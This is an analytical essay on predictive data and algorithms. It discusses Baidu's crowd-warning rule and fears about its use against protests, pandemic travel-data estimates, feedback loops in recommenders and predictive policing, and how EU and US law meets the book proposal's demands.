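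The Baidu case fits the argument much better. Baidu runs China's largest search engine and a popular map service. On New Year's Eve 2014, a crush on the Shanghai waterfront killed 36 people and injured 49. Zhou, Pei and Wu (2016), in *Early Warning of Human Crowds Based on Query Data from Baidu Map*, started from the fact that people tend to look up a route before they set out. On about 80 percent of days in 2014, searches for the waterfront peaked an hour before the number of people there did. The researchers, who worked at Baidu, proposed a warning whenever

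log *m* > *μ* + *ασ*

where *m* is the number of searches for a place in the current hour, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of each day's peak over a year. The operator chooses *α*. A low value catches more crowds and raises more false alarms. Warnings came one to three hours ahead.

The researchers counted a crowd as abnormal if it exceeded the usual daily peak by three standard deviations. Under their statistical assumptions, such a crowd would appear on about one day in 740, so there are few real cases to learn from. An Italian researcher quoted in Blitz Quotidiano's *Baidu, il Google cinese, lancia nuovo super algoritmo* similarly objected that the system seemed to work well for ordinary gatherings but not for the rare ones that matter.

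Vespignani and Copioli accept that such a system could prevent accidents, but ask who can say that the authorities won't one day use it to suppress protests. Rijtano, the co-author of the published book, had asked this in almost the same words in the newspaper *la Repubblica* in 2016. A Baidu spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* (reposted by Navarino Investment, 2016) that the aim was not to find protests, and that the police would probably know about unrest much earlier than a few hours ahead. One of the researchers said in the same article that Baidu could easily open the algorithm to local governments.

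Baidu also argued that the system raised no privacy issue, because it used only totals and could not identify anyone. That may be right, but it does not address the worry about protests, because police can close a square before a demonstration if they know the place and time, even if they don't know who will attend. One person can do little to prevent this by no longer using the map, since the total would barely change.

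Chinese institutions have since proposed the use that the proposal warned about, though not with Baidu's system. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from the Fujian Police Academy for AI that combines cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn of "potential mass incidents", an official term that covers protests and strikes. Another patent is aimed at petitioners, people who seek redress from the authorities. Its criteria for treating them as high-risk include lacking steady work for over a year and not leaving home for seven days. It is uncertain how many of these systems the authorities will deploy. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes leaked documents about forecasts for individuals, which would link people's movements to their online activity to anticipate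 what "harmful" individuals might do next, and with whom.

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that the unpredictability of so many people will remain the Chinese Communist Party's weak point. This is a good reason to doubt that surveillance can be complete, but repression can work despite many errors. If the police close a square on a false alarm, they inconvenience some shoppers, and they may accept that in order to stop the protests they do predict.

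### The epilogue and the nuclear comparison

The published book returns to the subject of power in its epilogue, which De Toni summarises in his review. Prediction requires computing infrastructure and large quantities of data, so Vespignani expects economic inequality to extend to the ability to predict, leaving some governments able to foresee events that others cannot. He also expects that those who can predict will not want to say so, which will make it hard to achieve transparency or write clear rules.

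Some forecasts are kept secret because people respond to them. A health agency may want that response, but a government that expects a protest, or an investor who expects a crash, gains more by not publishing the forecast. Secrecy may also create a larger gap between governments than differences in computing power do, since a country without a forecasting institute can still use an epidemic forecast if it is published.

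How far power concentrates depends on the task. Baidu could anticipate crowds because, by its researchers' account, its map had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market. A small rival could not have copied the system just by hiring better programmers. The ability to persuade seems easier to spread. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a small, freely available model extra training for persuasion, and it became at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. They see a danger both from powerful companies with the best training methods and from extremists with a modest computer.

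Vespignani compares data and algorithms with nuclear research, and considers them a scientific revolution of the same size. National and international agencies supervised the development of nuclear technology, whereas data and algorithms are in private hands. In De Toni's account, the big technology companies produce both the method, which he likens to the nuclear science, and the data, which he likens to the plutonium, and they also control the channels that carry the data.

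The comparison works as an argument for oversight. If a technology can alter relations between states, or between a state and its citizens, it is odd to let the firms that profit from it make the decisions about it. The comparison also correctly identifies data as the scarce ingredient, since Cambridge Analytica used free software but bought its data.

It is much less useful as a model for supervising prediction. Plutonium is a physical material that is difficult to make, and inspectors can weigh it. Data can be in many places at once, so an inspector who confirms that one copy is gone learns very little about the others. The ICO found data that seemed to come from Kogan's project on servers and in personal email accounts, and evidence that he had shared some with two universities and another company. Cambridge Analytica's director had signed a certificate that all of it was gone, while his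 staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked.

Nuclear material has civilian uses, but few facilities handle it, and a state can license each one. By contrast, shops, hospitals and bus companies all hold data that could be used for prediction, mostly for harmless purposes. The same records of people's movements can help plan a bus route or locate a demonstration. Public control of nuclear technology also gave governments control of it, and some of them used it to build weapons. This matters in the Baidu case, where the concern is use by government.

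### The remedies

The proposal stresses public awareness more than any other remedy. Vespignani and Copioli want people to know what "artificial seers" can do with their information, and call being more conscious of the technology "the key" to preventing manipulation and control. They emphasise awareness because they see no way to return to life before the technology. The alternative would be to throw away one's smartphone and live offline, giving up every kind of technological interaction.

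That is a fair reason to want an informed public, but awareness alone gives an individual little control. More than 99 percent of the people whose data Kogan's app collected had never used it. They could have blocked the collection in their Facebook settings if they had known that a friend's quiz could expose their data. The Baidu system had no setting that would have made a difference. Awareness is more useful when it leads voters or customers to demand rules.

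The proposal raises the questions of how governments should regulate algorithms "before it is too late" and which information should be proprietary and which public. Its outline does not answer the second question. The nuclear comparison suggests agencies with national and international powers, but De Toni's summary does not include a design for one.

Companies and governments with predictive capability would have to disclose it themselves, but Vespignani expects them to stay silent. The notice to individuals that opacity calls for would not be enough, because the public would need to know what an organisation can predict, including predictions it has not yet acted on. De Toni reports the problem but does not mention a duty to disclose that would solve it.

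Vespignani thinks that, for now, the only check comes from universities. Publicly funded laboratories can show openly what data, algorithms and simulations can do, so that society does not have to learn it from the companies. He directs a laboratory that does this kind of work, so he has an interest in the recommendation, but the argument is sound within limits. The Google Flu Trends evaluation and the persuasion experiments were checks of this sort. However, researchers can only test what they can access, and De Toni adds that the companies release data to public research little by little.

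The most hopeful proposal is to use data "similarly to a public asset", for purposes such as predicting migration or the impact of climate change. Vespignani and Copioli give the example of Global Pulse, a United Nations programme that applies big data to development policy and humanitarian aid. They mention projects that use social media to study perceptions of migrants and refugees, track the consequences of climate change and monitor HIV prevention programmes, but give no results. They also do not explain whether companies would have to hand over data, who would pay, or what would stop a government from using a migration forecast to turn people away.

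The largest gap is that neither the proposal nor De Toni's summary specifies what would count as a predictor or who would license or inspect one. Baidu's warning rule needs only an average, a standard deviation and a threshold, so licensing the algorithm would be pointless. A regulator would have to either control access to the map searches or allow the warnings for stadium safety and forbid them for policing protests. In the second case, the inspector would need to be independent of the police and able to see how they used the warnings.

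## Vespignani's later positions and the rules made since 2019

The 2019 book proposal left open which information should be public and which proprietary. Vespignani returned to the question a year later in *Computational social science: Obstacles and opportunities* (Lazer, Pentland et al., 2020), where he and fourteen co-authors argued that company data are too important, and too expensive to collect in any other way, to stay closed to publicly funded research.

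Academics at the time got such data through public interfaces that some platforms let outside programs query, by working on it inside companies, or through private arrangements that often came with nondisclosure agreements. Companies could withdraw access at will, and many were restricting it, partly because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and new European privacy law. One of the article's examples of cooperation was a feed of pandemic-related posts that Twitter offered to approved researchers. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023.

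Access alone would not solve the problem, because a platform's records also reflect how its own software influences people. If a site offers someone ten football videos and they watch three, the log doesn't show whether they like football or just watched what was offered. Lazer and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to build their own infrastructure, with volunteers contributing data and time, and to record how the major platforms' algorithms behave over time. Such a record would have helped outsiders work out what went wrong with Google Flu Trends.

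The article also called for rigorous auditing of platforms and for laws that "allow and mandate ethical data access". This goes well beyond the proposal's appeal to public awareness. Such laws would take the decision about access away from companies, although the article accepts that any data-sharing agreement involves some negotiation over what researchers may study. A company should never be able to veto what a paper says.

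Fifteen academics wrote the article, and they have an obvious interest in getting more data for academics. Academics have also misused data. Aleksandr Kogan, who sold Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica's parent company, was an academic. The article's main safeguard is the secure data centre, whose staff decide who gets access, monitor what results leave the building and enforce privacy rules. Some governments already share their own records this way. Consent is a harder problem because people who share information about themselves also reveal something about their friends, and the article does not solve it. It notes that the Human Genome Project spent more than $300 million on ethical, legal and social questions, and calls for large investments here as well.

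### Travel data in the pandemic

The pandemic had already begun when the article appeared, and it gave Vespignani an example of company data serving the public. He described it on 25 March 2025 to the Italian parliament's commission of inquiry into the handling of COVID-19. According to the transcript, Senato della Repubblica's *Audizione di Alessandro Vespignani* (2025), his team distrusted the case numbers coming out of China in January 2020, so it used an international database of airline traffic to work backwards from infected travellers found in other countries.

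The principle fits in one line:

cases at the origin ≈ *E* / (*p* × *d*)

*E* is the number of cases found abroad, *p* is the chance that an infected person flies abroad while infected, and *d* is the share of those travellers whom the destination countries detect. Suppose that one infected person in 600 flies out and that Thailand and Japan have found three cases. There are then about 1,800 infections at the origin if the two countries have found every case, or about 4,500 if they have found only 40 percent. Early in an outbreak nobody knows *d*, so it is safest to set it to 1 and treat the result as a minimum.

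Vespignani's slides for the hearing, *Analisi e intelligence epidemiologica nelle prime fasi della pandemia*, give the real figures. By 18 January, research groups in Boston and London had calculated that there were more than 2,500 cases. On 23 January the official count was 571, and a day later the Boston estimate was above 12,000. A fuller analysis in February put infections in Wuhan on 22 January at about 118,000, with a 90 percent range of 62,000 to 200,000. The January estimates were therefore far too low, but they were correct as minimums and enough to show that the virus was spreading widely between people.

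This calculation poses little threat to privacy because it needs only the number of passengers on each route. Forecasting what happens inside a city requires more personal data. Lazer and colleagues mention Cuebiq, a company that collects location data from phones and gave researchers anonymised records of people's movements during the pandemic. Removing names offers limited protection, because the addresses where a phone spends every night and every weekday can reveal who owns it. District totals are safer but lose some of the detail that makes the data useful.

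Such data can also show who is able to follow the rules. One of Vespignani's slides cites a study of mobile phone records in Santiago, Chile, which found that richer areas became more isolated after the government imposed restrictions, and suffered much less from the epidemic. A health ministry could use that finding to direct support to poorer districts. But it would get the next set of records only if a phone company chose to share them, and in 2020 Lazer and colleagues doubted that companies would keep sharing after the emergency.

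### What he now says forecasts can do

The pandemic seems to have made Vespignani more careful about the oracle's role. In the February newspaper interview *Vespignani*, Capocci (2022) describes him as one of the few scientists who could say "I don't know", and quotes him as saying that nobody could predict which direction the virus would take. At the 2025 hearing he limited epidemic forecasts to about four weeks. Anything longer is a scenario, used to answer a question such as "if we close the schools, roughly what happens?", and depends on assumptions about behaviour that never quite come true.

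Vespignani told the commission that modellers are contractually obliged to include a worst case because it serves as the benchmark for every other option. Everybody discusses this scenario, he said, but it is the one that practically never happens, because governments and people react. He blamed part of the public confusion on newspapers that printed a different person's calculation every day. He proposes that each country have a national centre for epidemic forecasting, similar to a weather service, that combines many models and publishes one result with its range of uncertainty. According to the slides, these centres should also set up data sharing before an emergency.

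He was equally firm that scientists should inform politicians, who make the decisions. Another study on his slides found that closing sectors such as manufacturing and construction raised unemployment considerably and reduced deaths only marginally. A model can estimate both effects, but it cannot determine how many job losses are acceptable to prevent a death. The rule is sensible, though it also protects Vespignani from blame for what governments did, since he had advised the first Trump administration's COVID task force.

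He had also given an interview to the newspaper *La Stampa* four months before the hearing. The ISI Foundation's *An interview by Alessandro Vespignani published on La Stampa* (2024) summarises it as a warning about vulnerability to future health crises and a call to integrate science better into policymaking. The abstract of his October 2025 lecture, published by UCLA Library (2025), has a more confident tone than his parliamentary testimony, stating that computing power, AI and richer data will make it possible to "turn complexity into foresight".

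### The feedback loop between people and algorithms

Vespignani had already pointed out in his 2009 article that people respond to forecasts. Recommendation systems, the algorithms that suggest videos, products or routes, make that response part of a continuous loop. People's choices become training data, the system's suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices train the next version. *Human-AI coevolution* (2025), by Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, proposes a new research field to study this loop. Vespignani is one of the article's seventeen authors and is also listed on its 2023 preprint. The journal credits him only with "validation", so the article's arguments are best read as the group's rather than specifically his.

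Their clearest example is traffic. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, and its narrow streets became so full that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 drivers can take either a highway that needs 30 minutes or a side road that needs 15 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 40 cars on it. If the app recommends the side road to everybody because it is empty, the trip takes 15 + 1000/40 = 40 minutes. The app then records the jam and sends the next drivers back to the highway, the side road empties, and the cycle repeats.

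A better-designed app would send only 600 cars down the side road. Both routes would then take 30 minutes, so nobody could do better by switching, but the side road would save no one any time. If only 300 cars used it, they would need 22.5 minutes, the other 700 would still need 30, and the average would fall to 27.75. The app would have to withhold a faster route from 700 of its users to achieve this. The example illustrates Pedreschi and colleagues' objection that companies design recommenders for individual benefit and neglect the common good. They cite a traffic simulation in which navigation services could increase travel times and carbon emissions once enough drivers used them.

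They also describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of the policing loop, in which software sends officers wherever earlier officers recorded crime. Let *p* be the share of patrols that go to district A, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in A and in B. A's share of the new records is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If the districts have equal crime rates, this is *p*, so an imbalance in the old records never corrects itself. If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.5 and A already gets 80 percent of patrols, A produces 83 percent of new records and gets more patrols next time. Eventually it gets nearly all of them, although its crime rate is only a fifth higher than B's. The remedy is to give less weight to records from places the police visit often. Multiplying A's records by (1 − *p*) and B's by *p* changes A's share to *a*/(*a* + *b*), or about 55 percent, whatever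 the starting point. Pedreschi and colleagues take the simulation as a sign that small changes to an algorithm can make a large difference.

The social effects they list are less certain. Shopping recommendations may lead each customer to buy a wider variety of products while reducing the variety bought overall, because everyone discovers the same ones. Chatbots trained on chatbot-written text may lose variety in their language. An experiment on Twitter found that the personalised feed amplified political messages, and those of the mainstream right more than those of the left. But a study of YouTube found that recommendations contributed to polarisation mainly through users' existing preferences. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that studies in this field often contradict each other because they use different data and methods.

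Few studies have observed the whole loop. Typical data show what people chose, but not what the system had recommended just before, or when the company retrained it. Without this information, researchers can't tell whether a system predicts people's tastes or produces them. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021), which Vespignani also co-wrote, had raised this distinction and argued for combining tests of predictions with research into causes. In Northeastern University's article *The interaction between humans and artificial intelligence demands a new field* (2024), Vespignani said the coevolution framework would help to identify risks such as polarisation and bias. That fairly describes a research programme, but it is a much weaker claim than a finding that algorithms already define the future.

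Pedreschi and colleagues want platforms to provide interfaces through which outside researchers could run controlled experiments, for instance by changing a recommender's settings for one group of users. They also want governments to promote evaluation of the loop's effects, much as they do with pollution and the side effects of drugs. Borrowing from Marx, they ask who owns the "means of recommendation", and they favour political intervention to spread them among many smaller companies. This goes further than the book's complaint about private control of data, but they don't say how a government would do it. Breaking up a navigation company, for example, would not by itself make the smaller companies consider how their routes affect Leonia.

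### How far European law meets the book's demands

The main hope expressed in the book was that people would know what others can predict about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, partly provides for this. When a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person concerned must be told, can get meaningful information about the logic involved and can usually demand that a human review it. The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened these rights. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In February 2025 it ruled that providing a complex formula does not count as an explanation, in a case brought by a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

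These rules usually do not cover predictions with milder effects, such as those used to choose which advertisement someone sees. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the rules to make automated decisions easier to justify when a contract requires a decision.

The AI Act also partly meets the demand for protection against manipulation. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deceptive or subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit weaknesses such as age or poverty. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's choices in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, which would be difficult to prove for a message that shifts a few votes. The Act separately classifies systems meant to influence voting as high-risk and requires testing and human oversight for them. Those requirements were originally due to take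 effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

A more specific EU law has applied to political microtargeting since October 2025. Political advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if the data came from those people and they explicitly agreed to this use. The law also forbids profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions. Kogan's method, which took data from the friends of people who used his app, would break both rules. For paid advertising, European law as written now largely meets the book's demand.

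The AI Act does much less about prediction by the state. It bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and predicting from a person's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime. Forecasts about places are generally outside the second ban, so the policing loop that Ensign and colleagues simulated remains legal. A system like Baidu's, which counts map searches to anticipate a crowd, does not profile anybody, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The Act therefore does not address the book proposal's concern that a government could forecast a protest in order to suppress it, although other laws protect the right to demonstrate.

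The Digital Services Act has done the most for openness. All but the smallest online platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that does not use profiling, assess every year the risks their systems pose to society, and pay for independent audits. Researchers can apply to a national authority for access to these platforms' internal data. Pedreschi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how this would work, and the Commission settled the procedure in rules that took effect in October 2025. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Platforms can ask for changes to a request to protect trade secrets.

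This comes close to the legal access that Lazer and colleagues wanted, and it helps universities act as the public check proposed for them in the book. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the law opens data only for research on risks to society in the EU, and researchers still need the company's consent to run experiments on a live platform, such as changing its settings to see what happens.

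Vespignani's call to use private data as a public asset has also been partly met. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, public bodies can require companies to hand over data needed to respond to an emergency, including an epidemic. A health ministry would no longer have to rely on companies' goodwill, as it did in 2020. The power is much narrower outside emergencies, which is a problem for the forecasting centres Vespignani wants, since they would need to build and test their models before an emergency.

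No European body supervises prediction the way the nuclear comparison suggests. Data protection authorities, national digital regulators and the Commission's AI Office each cover part of it. They can investigate and impose fines, but nobody needs a general licence to predict what people will do.

These laws also impose no general duty on companies or states to disclose their predictive capability. Data protection law governs what an organisation does with data about particular people. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can order the largest platforms to explain how their algorithms work, but the explanations need not become public. Vespignani expected those who can predict to keep quiet about it, and the law still mostly allows them to.

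The United States regulates prediction mainly by its use. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender who rejects someone because of a credit report must tell them so and disclose the score. This notice is clearer than what many Europeans get, but federal law has no general equivalent for predictions about a person's politics or habits. Some states go further. Rules California adopted in 2025 require businesses, from January 2027, to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, and in many cases to let them opt out.
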